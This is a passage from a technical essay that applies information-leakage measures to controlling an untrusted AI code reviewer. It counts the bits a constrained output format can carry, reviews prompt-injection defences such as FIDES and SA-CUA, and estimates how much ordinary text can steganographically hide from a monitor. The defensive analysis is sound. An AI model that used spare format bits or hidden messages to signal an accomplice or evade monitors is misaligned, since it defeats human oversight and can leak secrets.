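| Chance of success with eight guesses | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4.5 quadrillion | Certain |
| Expected gain if a right guess earns 1, a wrong one costs 1 and the attacker may decline | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

A defender can't draw up a table for every purpose a receiver might have, but one theorem covers every table that has no negative entries.

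**Theorem.** If a channel has a min-entropy capacity of $k$ bits, then for every prior and every non-negative gain function, observing its output multiplies the receiver's best expected gain by at most $2^k$.

**Proof.** Write $m_y$ for the largest probability that any secret gives to output y. By the definition of capacity, the $m_y$ add up to $2^k$. Since no gain is negative, replacing $p(y \mid x)$ by $m_y$ cannot lower any term:

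$$V_g(X \mid Y) \le \sum_y \max_w \sum_x p(x)\,m_y\,g(w,x) = \sum_y m_y \cdot V_g(X) = 2^k\, V_g(X)$$

Alvim and colleagues call this the Miracle Theorem, a name from an earlier paper. The proof is short, and the result applies to any secret, any starting knowledge, and even actions nobody has thought of yet. The same factor applies to harm when the entries measure damage.

In the code review, a flaw is equally likely to be in any of the 50 files, and the engineer has time to open five, so the chance of finding it without help is 10%. A verdict with three possible values has a capacity of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, so even a perfectly helpful reviewer that could send only the verdict could at most triple that chance, to 30%. The reviewer would achieve this by agreeing with the engineer beforehand that each verdict stands for a different group of five files. An accomplice looking for a password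 in the files faces the same limit.

Capacity is also more cautious than the leakage for one particular prior, as a cancer test in Alvim and colleagues' paper shows. The test is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it, and one person in 125 has cancer. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9.4%. The best single guess is still "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But the test is very useful to a doctor who cares much more about finding a cancer than about confirming good health. With a gain of 1 for a detected cancer and 1/124 for a correct all-clear, the test raises the expected gain by a factor of 1.83, which is the limit given by the capacity formula (0.90 + 0.93). Similarly, when flaws in software changes are rare, a defender who measured only min-entropy leakage could wrongly conclude that the verdict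 carries no information.

The condition that gains be non-negative is essential. In the last row of the table of programs, the attacker's best move before seeing anything is to decline, which is worth 0. The one-in-eight program raises that to 1/8, and multiplying 0 by a finite factor can't give 1/8. Adding 1 to every entry would remove the negative number, but the gain would then go from 1 to 1.125. The ratio therefore depends on where the defender sets zero on the scale, while the difference is 1/8 in both cases.

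### Ratios and differences

Multiplicative leakage is the ratio of the gain after to the gain before, and additive leakage is the difference between them. To show why a defender may need both, Alvim and colleagues describe a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that picks a user at random and reveals that user's password.

For an attacker who needs the whole database, the chance of success rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$. For an attacker who would accept any one password, it rises from 1/1,024 to 1. Both chances increase by a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits. The additive leakage is negligible for the first attacker and about 0.999 for the second.

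Differences can mislead too. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 both add 0.3, but the first turns a hopeless attack into a plausible one. Alvim and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

The ratio is better when the receiver's prior and aims are unknown, since the $2^k$ theorem holds for every prior and every aim. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) builds a wider family of measures on the same kind of multiplicative increase. The difference is better when the gains can be measured in money, because additive leakage is then what the output is worth to an attacker, who can compare it with the cost of the attack.

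A bound on the ratio also bounds the difference, provided the defender can estimate the original gain. With a non-negative gain function, a channel of k bits adds at most $(2^k - 1)$ times that gain. If an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a password, a three-way verdict can at most triple it, adding two in a million. If the attacker already has a 40% chance, the same verdict could make success certain. A small bit count is therefore reassuring only about things the attacker was unlikely to achieve without the channel.

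Calculating the worst additive leakage directly is harder than adding up the largest probabilities. Alvim and colleagues proved that, even for one-guess attacks, deciding whether it can exceed a given threshold for some prior is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known and probably none exists. For a known prior, they can find the worst case over a broad class of gain functions in time proportional to the size of the table of probabilities $p(y \mid x)$.

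### Processing cannot add information

Organisations often put something between the untrusted model and the person who acts on its output, such as a filter or a program that shortens the comment. The data-processing inequality guarantees that this can't increase leakage, as long as the extra step has no information of its own about the secret. If Y depends on the secret X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then

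$$V_g(X \mid Z) \le V_g(X \mid Y)$$

for every prior and gain function. The reason is simple: a receiver who sees Y could always run the extra step privately, look at Z and then act as the receiver of Z would.

Suppose the reviewer knows which of the 50 files contains the flaw and outputs its number. The engineer's chance of naming the file rises from 1/50 to 1, a leakage of 5.64 bits. Now suppose the files are in five folders of ten, and trusted software replaces the file number with the name of the file's folder. The chance falls to 1/10 and the leakage to $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. No later program can recover the file number from the folder name alone.

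Min-entropy leakage and g-leakage obey the data-processing inequality, whether leakage is calculated as a ratio or a difference. Mutual information and leakage measured by the average number of guesses also obey it, since Alvim and colleagues showed that both are additive g-leakages with suitable gain functions. The entropy of the output does not, because adding random digits to a review would raise it. Measures of usable information, which account for the receiver's limited computing power, don't obey it either, because a step such as decryption can make information easier to use.

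The condition about outside information is easy to break in an AI system. Suppose a trusted model rewrites the reviewer's comment but has also read the files that contain the password. Its rewrite can then reveal more about the password than the original comment did. The inequality holds only for a rewriter that sees nothing but the comment, or for the part of the leak that comes from the reviewer.

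Alvim and colleagues also cite the converse. If channel A never leaks more than channel B, for any prior or gain function, then A is equivalent to B followed by some processing. A channel with fewer outputs can still leak more under some gain functions. A yes-or-no answer to "is the flaw in file 31?" has a capacity of 1 bit, less than the 2.32 bits of the folder name, but someone who cares only about file 31 learns everything they want to know from that answer and only part of it from the folder name.

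Secrets that the model never read may leak through correlations. In the standard example from database privacy, someone knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, so statistics about Lithuanian women reveal his height. Alvim and colleagues proved that the capacity of the original channel still limits such leaks, whatever correlations people later discover. The count for a review therefore also covers facts about the organisation that an outsider could infer from the review.

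### Measuring influence

All the measures so far describe what a receiver learns. For steering, the concern is how much of a trusted decision comes from an untrusted source. Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Quantification of Integrity*, call this contamination, and define it as the information that a user learns about untrusted inputs by observing trusted inputs and outputs:

$$\text{contamination} = I(U_{\text{in}};\, T_{\text{out}} \mid T_{\text{in}})$$

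The formula is the same as one for leakage, with "untrusted" in place of "secret" and "trusted" in place of "public". The bar means that the calculation takes the trusted inputs as known. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a program combines a trusted random bit with an untrusted random bit and outputs 1 if they differ. The output alone reveals nothing about the untrusted bit, but the output and the trusted bit together determine it, so the contamination is 1 bit. Likewise, an engineer who has the files open may learn a lot from a comment that means nothing to an outsider. Counting outputs covers this case, because a channel with $N$ outputs carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of contamination whatever the overseer already knows.

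Clarkson and Schneider use "suppression" for the amount of good information that goes missing, which contamination doesn't measure. A program that outputs a trusted value next to an untrusted one is contaminated, even if its user ignores the untrusted part, but it suppresses nothing, while a program that garbles the trusted value with random noise suppresses information without any contamination. A limit on the number of bits can't prevent suppression, because a reviewer that approves every change carries no bits in its verdict and still leaves out everything the correct verdict would have told the engineer.

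James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song applied a similar idea to real software in 2009, in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence*. They wanted to improve taint tracking, a technique that follows untrusted data through a running program and raises an alarm when the data reaches somewhere sensitive, such as the address of the next instruction. The alarm is all or nothing, so it goes off both when an attack overwrites that address and when a server working normally reads a menu choice from the network and jumps to one of six routines.

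They translated the steps the program had taken into a logical formula linking input to value, then used automated solvers to count the values the input could produce, either exactly or within narrow probabilistic limits. The influence is the base-2 logarithm of that count, so a choice among six routines gives 2.6 bits and complete control of a 32-bit address gives 32 bits. They tested the method on vulnerable network servers, including those that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms attacked, and it separated the real attacks from the false alarms.

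*Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) objects that this measure can mislead because it treats all values as equally dangerous. The objection applies to the code review too. By this measure, a severity field with ten values gives the model more influence than a verdict with three, but only the verdict can get a harmful change merged. A gain function can represent that difference if somebody decides what each outcome is worth.

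### Why exact bounds are hard to check

*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2010) proves that checking whether a program leaks at most a given amount, such as 2 bits, is very hard in general. The problem is PP-hard whether leakage is measured by mutual information, min-entropy leakage, the reduction in the average number of guesses, or capacity, even for simple programs that have no loops and handle only true-or-false values. PP-hard means at least as hard as deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs make a logical formula true. Checking that the same simple programs leak nothing is also hard, but most theorists believe it is easier.

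The measures differ in how many runs it takes to disprove a claimed limit. Two runs can disprove a claim of zero leakage if they have the same public input but different secrets and different outputs. Disproving a claim that capacity is at most q bits takes $\lfloor 2^q \rfloor + 1$ runs that share a public input and all have different outputs, which is four runs for a limit of $\log_2 3$ bits and 1,025 for 10 bits. No fixed number of runs is enough to disprove a limit on mutual information, because mutual information is an average and the rest of the program's behaviour could always bring it down.

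Random testing cannot establish an upper limit either. *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs* (Boreale, 2014) compares a program that always outputs 0 with one that outputs 1 only if its input is 42. Their capacities are 0 and 1 bit, but a tester who samples inputs at random will almost never see the difference. An untrusted model could deliberately behave like the second program. Tools that analyse the source code can give valid upper limits, but some are too loose to be useful. Boreale reports that one such tool, CacheAudit, proved good limits for encryption software but not for sorting algorithms.

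These results concern programs whose set of outputs is unknown. A defender can avoid the problem with a trusted filter that allows only a fixed list of outputs, which can be counted without analysing the model.

### Which measure answers which question

The last column shows what a count of three possible verdicts guarantees.

| Question | Measure | Limit for a three-way verdict |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the receiver's uncertainty fall on average? | Mutual information | 1.58 bits |
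| How much likelier is a correct guess in one try? | Min-entropy leakage | 3 times |
| How much better can the receiver do at a particular task? | g-leakage | 3 times, if no gain is negative |
| What is the most that can leak, whatever the secret and the prior? | Capacity | 1.58 bits |
| How much does the receiver gain in absolute terms? | Additive leakage | Twice the original gain, if no gain is negative |
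| How much untrusted information reaches a trusted result? | Contamination | 1.58 bits |
| How many different values can the model give the verdict? | Influence, as Newsome and colleagues count it | 3 values, or 1.58 bits |
| How much of the correct answer is missing? | Suppression | None |

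## Counting the outputs of a constrained format

A trusted filter can check each finished output and let only permitted ones reach the overseer. Constrained decoding enforces the format during generation by blocking every token that would break it. Developers mostly use it so that other programs can read the output, but it also gives a defender a definite set of outputs to count.

### From a format to a token mask

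*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) presents a method for constraining a model's output to a format that a regular expression can describe. A regular expression is a pattern that stands for a set of strings. Software turns the pattern into a finite automaton, a machine that reads characters one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Before the model writes anything, the software builds a table of the tokens the automaton could read from each state.

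For each new token, the software looks up the automaton's current state and gets a mask, a list with a 1 for every allowed token and a 0 for every other token. It multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}$$

It then samples a token from the new probabilities and moves the automaton to its next state.

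Willard and Louf illustrate this with a format for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask blocks only "A". If the software samples "1", the same four tokens remain available. If it samples ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" are allowed from then on.

The mask also has to block tokens that lead to a dead end. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) counts a token as valid only if it leads to a live state, from which the automaton can still reach a complete string. The model may still hit its token limit before it completes a valid output, and trusted software then has to send the standard "escalate" review instead.

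Formats with nested brackets, such as JSON (a common text format for structured data), need a pushdown automaton, which also has a stack to track open brackets. According to *XGrammar-2* (2026), the XGrammar engine follows the model's output with such an automaton and stores much of each mask in advance. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) computed masks for complex programming languages up to 700 times faster than earlier methods, and generation ran almost as fast as without constraints.

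Masking can change which valid output the model is likely to give. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that each mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to write it. Suppose the only permitted answers are "approve" and "reject". The model gives "approve" a probability of 40% and "re" 60%, but would follow "re" with "ject" only 1% of the time, because it was about to write "review". Without the mask, 98.5% of its valid answers would be "approve", but with the mask it gives "reject" 60% of the time, because only "ject" can follow "re". This affects the quality of the answers but not the count, which depends only on which outputs are possible.

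### Multiplying and adding options

If a format has separate fields and allows every combination, the number of outputs is the product of the options. The three short fields of the code review give

$$3 \times 10 \times 50 = 1{,}500 \text{ outputs}, \qquad \log_2 1{,}500 \approx 10.6 \text{ bits}$$

A review with only these fields can therefore make a reader at most 1,500 times as likely to guess a secret in one try. The maximum increase would raise the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN from 1 in 10,000 to 15%, but a random 64-bit key would still be practically impossible to guess.

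The comment has a far higher ceiling. With 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, it can carry

$$200 \times \log_2 200{,}000 \approx 3{,}520 \text{ bits}$$

which is enough for 55 such keys. Allowing shorter comments as well adds less than a thousandth of a bit, because almost all the possible comments have the full length. The ceiling for the whole review is about 3,530 bits, and 99.7% of it comes from the comment. Most of the comments in this count are gibberish, so the number of bits that can survive in text an engineer would accept needs a separate calculation.

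The values allowed in one field often depend on another field, in which case the total is the sum of the counts for each branch. In the code review, severity and file number matter only if the verdict is "escalate". A format that requires both fields to be zero for the other verdicts allows one approval, one rejection and 500 escalations, for a total of 502 outputs, or 9.0 bits. Without this rule, the format allows 500 versions of an approval that all have the same effect on the merging software. The model could choose among them to send almost 9 bits to anyone who sees the full record.

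Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decode-Time Grammars*, use a related figure, which they call free bits. It adds up the logarithms of the mask sizes over one finished output:

$$\text{free bits} = \sum_t \log_2 |M_t|$$

where $|M_t|$ is the number of tokens that the mask allows at step t. They use it to describe how much freedom a mask left, not as a security limit, and one output's figure can be misleading as a limit. If each option in the 502-output format is a single token, an approval has 1.6 free bits and an escalation 10.6, while the correct count for the format is 9.0. The largest figure over all possible outputs is always a safe ceiling, but the figure for a single run may not be.

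Their work also shows that a field can look harmless and still allow many values. They had a small model write code that had to name an existing block of memory at one position. A standard grammar that allowed any identifier there left 32,451 possible first tokens, or about 15 bits in the first token alone. Their system instead builds the mask from the names the program has already declared, so a choice between two declared names carries 1 bit. For the same reason, the code reviewer should pick a file from a numbered list instead of typing its name.

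A format can also change while the model is writing. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) studies systems in which new grammar rules are added after the model has written part of its output. A defender then has to count every output that any of the possible later rules would allow, especially if the model's text determines which rules are added.

### Counting strings with a transfer matrix

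Multiplication fails when earlier characters restrict later ones. Suppose the reviewer marks each file in order, with a dot if it looks fine or an x if the engineer should open it. The engineer always reads the next file too after opening one, so the format forbids two x's in a row.

An automaton for this format needs two states. In state A, the last mark was a dot or there is no mark yet, so the model may write a dot, which leads back to A, or an x, which leads to B. In state B, the last mark was an x, and the model can only write a dot and return to A. A transfer matrix records the number of symbols that lead from each state to each other state:

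$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row is for state A and the second for state B. Multiplying the matrix by itself counts longer paths, so the number of accepted strings of length n is

$$N_n = u^{\mathsf T} M^n v$$

where u has a 1 for the starting state and 0 elsewhere, and v has a 1 for every state in which the string may end. Here the string may end in either state, and the counts for lengths 1 to 5 are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. The five strings of length 3 are "...", "..x", ".x.", "x.." and "x.x". Each count is the sum of the previous two, because a string starts either with a dot followed by any valid string, or with "x." followed by any valid string.

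For long strings, the matrix's largest eigenvalue λ determines how fast the count grows. In this example λ satisfies $\lambda^2 = \lambda + 1$, so λ is about 1.618 and each mark carries

$$\log_2 1.618 \approx 0.694 \text{ bits}$$

Shannon used this kind of calculation in 1948 to find the capacity of a noiseless channel that forbids some sequences, such as a telegraph code in which one space can't follow another. For 50 files, the rate gives about 34.7 bits. The exact count is 32,951,280,099 strings, or 34.9 bits. Without the rule, the format could carry 50 bits.

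The estimate can be much too low for short outputs. In Willard and Louf's decimal format, two tokens keep the number before its decimal point, two take it past the point, and two are available afterwards. The matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its largest eigenvalue is 2, which suggests 1 bit per token. But the exact number of outputs with n tokens is $(n+1)\,2^n$, because the model also chooses where to put the decimal point, if anywhere. Ten tokens therefore allow 11,264 outputs, or 13.5 bits instead of 10. A defender who needs a ceiling should calculate the exact count and use the eigenvalue only to compare formats.

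The same method works for nested formats if the designer limits the depth of nesting, because the automaton then has a finite number of states. Counting token sequences can give a different result from counting strings, because a word like "reject" might be one token or "re" followed by "ject". The finished text doesn't show which the model used, but a log of tokens does. If the software passes on plain text and hides the token count, the defender only has to count strings.

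### Where spare bits hide

A schema lists the fields of a record and their types, but even one that looks restrictive can allow many ways of writing the same information. In JSON, the order of the fields has no meaning, and white space is allowed between the elements of a record. The four fields can be written in 24 orders, and each of the 16 gaps between the record's elements can either contain a space or not. Together these choices carry 20.6 bits, almost twice as many as the verdict, severity and file number. JSON sets no limit on the amount of white space, so only the length of the output would limit this channel.

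| Freedom in the format | Example | Extra bits | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key order | Four fields in any order | 4.6 | Fix the order |
| White space | A space or no space in each of 16 gaps | 16 | Allow none |
| Spelling of numbers | 7, 7.0 or 7e0 | 1.6 | Allow whole numbers in one form |
| Low digits | A risk score with six decimal places, when the overseer uses only the first | 16.6 | Round to one place |
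| Optional fields | A version label that may be present or absent | 1 | Always include it |
| List order | Five different file numbers in any order | 6.9 | Sort the list |

The last row shows why each rule is worth counting separately. A list of five file numbers from 1 to 50 can carry 28.2 bits if repeats are allowed. Forbidding repeats lowers this only to 27.9 bits, but sorting the list as well lowers it to 21.0 bits.

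The engine also has to enforce the rules. In *STAGE* (2026), the XGrammar backend compiled only 798 of 851 test schemas. The other 53 used features it did not support, such as a ban on repeated list items or a requirement that a number be a multiple of another. If an engineer drops such a rule to make a schema compile, the defender has to count the outputs the format allows without it, or have trusted software check the rule afterwards.

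### Canonical form and unique answers

The remedy for all six freedoms in the table is a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing each possible value. Trusted software reads the model's output, keeps only the values, and sends the overseer a new record with a fixed field order, no optional white space, rounded numbers and sorted lists. By the data-processing inequality, the rewriting can't add information about what the model knows, and the defender needs to count only distinct values. This works only if the original text stays hidden. Many systems log raw outputs for debugging, and anyone who reads the log receives the spare bits.

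Canonical form removes different spellings of one answer, but it can't remove the choice between different correct answers. Suppose three of the 50 files contain serious flaws and the reviewer may name only one. Naming any of the three would be honest, so the choice can carry 1.6 bits without making the review less accurate. Code can carry more bits. If a patch has 20 places where the programmer could equally well write a step in either of two ways, there are more than a million correct patches that would pass the same tests, and the choice among them carries 20 bits.

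The safest questions have only one correct answer, which trusted software can check. The prime factors of 1,001 are 7, 11 and 13. A model could list them in six orders, but if the format requires ascending order, only one list is correct, and a simple program can verify it. The model can then either supply that list or fail to, which leaves 1 bit.

A designer can sometimes create a unique answer by adding a rule, such as asking for the lowest-numbered file that contains a flaw. But the rule removes the choice only if somebody can check that the answer follows it. To confirm that file 12 is the right answer, the engineer must know that files 1 to 11 have no flaws, which is most of the work the reviewer was supposed to do.

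### Small types as a defence against malicious input

Security engineers already use small output types to protect AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. In a common design, a quarantined model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text, and a planner that never sees that text decides which tools to call.

In FIDES, the system built by Costa and colleagues, the planner can ask the quarantined model for an answer of a particular type, and constrained decoding enforces the type. The answer's security label includes this type along with the answer's trust and secrecy levels. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry, from a Boolean (true or false) to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy can let the agent act on an untrusted Boolean derived from an email, on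 the grounds that it gives an attacker at most 1 bit of influence, but not on untrusted free text from the same email.

Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any of them does, and sees only true or false. If the answer is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the meeting details into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading it. The attacker has 1 bit of influence over whether the agent creates an event, but much more over what the event contains, because the details can be any text that fits the fields.

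Each label records only a type, and when the system combines two values, the result takes the larger of their types. Ten untrusted Booleans combined are therefore still labeled Boolean, although together they can carry 10 bits, so limiting repeated questions requires a separate running total.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner without policy checks, and 21 succeeded against FIDES without the checks. None succeeded against FIDES with the checks. When both planners had to follow the policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the ordinary planner, and 16% more with the stronger model o1.

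These tests didn't include constrained decoding, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. They are good evidence for the labels and policies, but they don't test whether 1 bit of influence is harmless. The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, doesn't show this either, because it doesn't cover the agent's choice of path, which is what a Boolean affects.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a security label. An explicit command, "endorse", relabels an untrusted value as trusted. They criticise FIDES because, when it lets a small value through, a reviewer can't tell an intended exception from a real leak.

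The bounded version of the command endorses a value only if it belongs to a fixed list. If an agent tags its replies with one of n categories, an attacker who controls the incoming email can pass at most $\log_2 n$ bits by changing the tag, and can't insert any other text. The program first makes a trusted copy of the value, then compares the copy with the list, and releases the copy only if it matches. The copy has to come first because anything that depends on a decision based on an untrusted value is also untrusted. The list has to be part of the program because if it were an input, nobody could calculate n in advance.

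Garby and colleagues have machine-checked proofs that endorsing data in this way does not weaken the language's protection of secrets, but they leave a formal proof of the $\log_2 n$ limit to future work. The limit also doesn't cover much of what their own agent does. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent has to endorse account numbers and payment amounts that it finds in files, and neither comes from a short list. With one model, removing all endorsement reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 out of 48, though the uncertainty on both figures is large. Trusting an account number in those tasks is justified because the user asked the agent to pay the bill in the file.

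### The right type but the wrong value

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, argue that a small type is not enough, because a single bit can send the planner down a harmful branch. Their agent, SA-CUA, operates a computer through its screen. Its quarantined model may return only types from a closed catalogue, such as an email address, a date, a package name or a choice among options the planner wrote. The system refuses free text and accepts a shell command only if a parser can break it into parts that each pass their own check.

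In 78 tasks written to show what types miss, the attacker replaces a correct value with a harmful one of the same type, such as a colleague's email address with a lookalike. These attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent 43.6% of the time with one model and 38.5% with another. None succeeded against SA-CUA or against CaMeL-CUA, an older system that also restricts types. But CaMeL-CUA completed only 18.8% and 29.5% of the tasks, respectively, and many of its runs failed before a wrong value could do any harm. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often such attacks would defeat a capable agent that relied on types alone, although a lookalike address does pass a check for email addresses.

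SA-CUA adds a check in which a component that never sees the untrusted value works out from trusted sources what it should be, for instance by looking up the colleague's address in the user's contact book. Ordinary software then compares the two. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a different address through. The check reduces a field with billions of possible values to two outcomes, match or no match. If the trusted component allows k different values, there are k + 1 outcomes.

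This protection makes the agent much less useful where no trusted source exists. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets some condition, where often only the seller can say whether it does. On 36 ordinary computer tasks without attacks, SA-CUA completed 30.6%, while the unprotected agent using the same model completed 58.3%.

Separate limits can be misleading, because several short items could together form free text. Their system normally hides untrusted parts of the screen from the planner, but reveals short items such as prices, dates and file sizes, because none of them is long enough to contain an instruction. To stop these items from being combined, it keeps them hidden if others in the same row or column would be revealed too.

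### When the model itself is the adversary

In all three systems, the adversary writes the data, and the models can be tricked but are not adversaries themselves. An attacker who plants text in an email may fail to get the quarantined model to answer in a particular way. An untrusted model can choose its answer deliberately every time, and it can use everything it has read, including confidential files that the email's author has never seen. The number of possible outputs still limits how much an untrusted model can pass, but the model can easily use spare bits in field order or white space, which an outside attacker would find hard to control.

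Typed answers and independent checks work as before if the untrusted model is the quarantined model and the planner is trusted, but most of the protection disappears if the untrusted model is the planner. The planner in FIDES chooses the type of each answer, so an untrusted planner could always ask for the largest type the policy allows. It could also encode information in the order of its tool calls. SA-CUA sometimes treats the planner's own knowledge as trusted evidence, and the agent that Garby and colleagues built lets its planner decide what to endorse. Neither makes sense if the planner is the adversary. People or trusted software therefore have to fix the format before the untrusted model sees the task.

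*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* treats the model as an adversary. Its filter maps every tool call to one of a declared set D of capabilities, such as reading a file, or to a denial, so each call carries at most $\log_2(|D|+1)$ bits. With ten capabilities and eight calls, there are $11^8$ (about 214 million) possible sequences, or 27.7 bits. But this counts only the capability names. A call also has arguments, such as which file to read or which address to contact, and a defender has to count those too if they reach another program.

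### What tight formats cost

Restricting the format can make a model's answers worse, though researchers disagree about why. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing in four formats, including JSON. For the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6 points. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, instead attributed the loss to the decoder and not to the request for a format.

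How an enforced format affects a model's score depends on the model and the format. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON than with free text. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with JSON on maths, but lost 59.4 points when the researchers enforced XML, another format for structured data. Constraints can also help weak models. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), enforcing both the format and the validity of the answer raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 0 to 17.6 on a test with JSON output.

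The largest losses come from leaving no room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini hard maths problems and forced it to answer through a function call, so in practice it wrote the values for the call without any working. Its accuracy fell to 10%. When the same model only had to produce valid JSON, with no fixed schema, the loss was small and not statistically significant.

A model can reason at length before giving its answer in a constrained format. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model solve the problem in free text before putting the answer into the required format. The code reviewer can likewise write as long a draft as it needs before filling in the verdict, severity and file number. If the software deletes the draft and nobody sees how long it took to write, the count for those three fields remains 10.6 bits. But then no monitor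 can check the draft for signs of bad intent.

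## Counting what ordinary text can hide

The code reviewer's 3,520-bit ceiling counts every possible comment, including gibberish that an engineer would distrust at once. A comment that has to look like normal text can hide far fewer bits. The number it can hide is called its steganographic capacity, and it depends on the test the text has to pass.

### Two definitions of successful hiding

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a choice between two explanations. A monitor reads a text and decides whether it came from the distribution of innocent texts, $P_C$, or from the distribution of texts with hidden messages, $P_S$. Cachin measures how hard this is by the relative entropy, also called the divergence, between the two:

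$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_y P_C(y)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(y)}{P_S(y)}$$

The fraction measures how strongly a text y favours the innocent explanation, and the sum averages its logarithm over innocent texts. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Cachin calls a scheme with zero divergence perfectly secure, because reading the text doesn't help the monitor guess whether it hides a message. If the divergence is at most ε bits, a monitor that never accuses an innocent writer will miss a hidden message with probability at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$. This lower bound is about 93% for ε = 0.1 and about 0.1% for ε = 10.

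A tiny change to a text can be easy to detect. In one of Cachin's examples, innocent messages are random strings with an even number of 1s, and the hiding method changes at most two digits but always leaves an odd number of 1s. The monitor catches every hidden message by counting the 1s, and the divergence is infinite.

Cachin's definition puts no limit on the monitor's computing power. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, require only that no efficient monitor can succeed. Their monitor knows the hiding method, the earlier conversation and the distribution of innocent text, and lacks only the secret key. It may even choose the messages to hide. It then receives either texts that contain those messages or innocent texts of the same length, and has to work out which. Its advantage is

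$$\big|\Pr[\text{answers "hidden"} \mid \text{hidden}] - \Pr[\text{answers "hidden"} \mid \text{innocent}]\big|$$

and the scheme is secure if every monitor with a realistic amount of time has a negligible advantage. Hopper and colleagues proved that this kind of hiding is possible exactly when two conditions hold. One-way functions must exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most of cryptography already assumes. The sender must also be able to draw samples of innocent text, and a language model can do that as often as it likes.

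Both definitions take the distribution of innocent text as given, and Cachin warned that everything depends on this assumption. For example, an encrypted message that looks exactly like random digits is perfectly hidden if innocent messages are also random digits, but no prison warden would let prisoners exchange random digits.

### Entropy as a ceiling

Perfect hiding limits the length of the hidden message. Suppose the reviewer and an outside accomplice share a key K, and the accomplice can recover the message M from the comment Y with the help of the key. If the message is independent of the key, then

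$$H(M) = I(M;Y \mid K) \le H(Y \mid K) \le H(Y)$$

When the hiding is perfect, Y has the same distribution as innocent text, so H(Y) is the entropy of innocent text. In Shannon's source with the letters A, B, C and D, the ceiling is therefore 1.75 bits a letter. A sender who used all four letters equally often could fit 2 bits into each, but a monitor would soon notice too many Cs and Ds.

Senders can get close to this ceiling for some sources. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) gives perfectly secure schemes for sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. Their rate can be made as close to the entropy as desired, and the sender doesn't need to know the source's statistics or share a key with the receiver. The paper also shows that for some other sources, any scheme that hides a fixed number of bits per symbol must be exponentially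 complex. The entropy is still a valid ceiling for those sources, but nobody could reach it in practice.

The ceiling also depends on what the monitor knows. Cachin lets the distribution of innocent text vary with outside circumstances, such as the news or the weather in the case of the prisoners' letters. In the code review, a monitor who has read the 50 files expects a narrower range of comments than one who hasn't, so a comment that must look normal to the first monitor can hide fewer bits.

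### Measured entropy and hiding rates

The entropy of a language model's text varies widely with the model and the task. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, measured it for three open models with about 7 billion parameters each as they answered users' instructions, sampling at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. The entropy averaged 0.62 bits per token for Llama 3, 0.82 for Mistral and 1.56 for Qwen2. These averages are low because the models usually give one token most of the probability. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) gives the same reason why modern models' text has little room for hidden messages.

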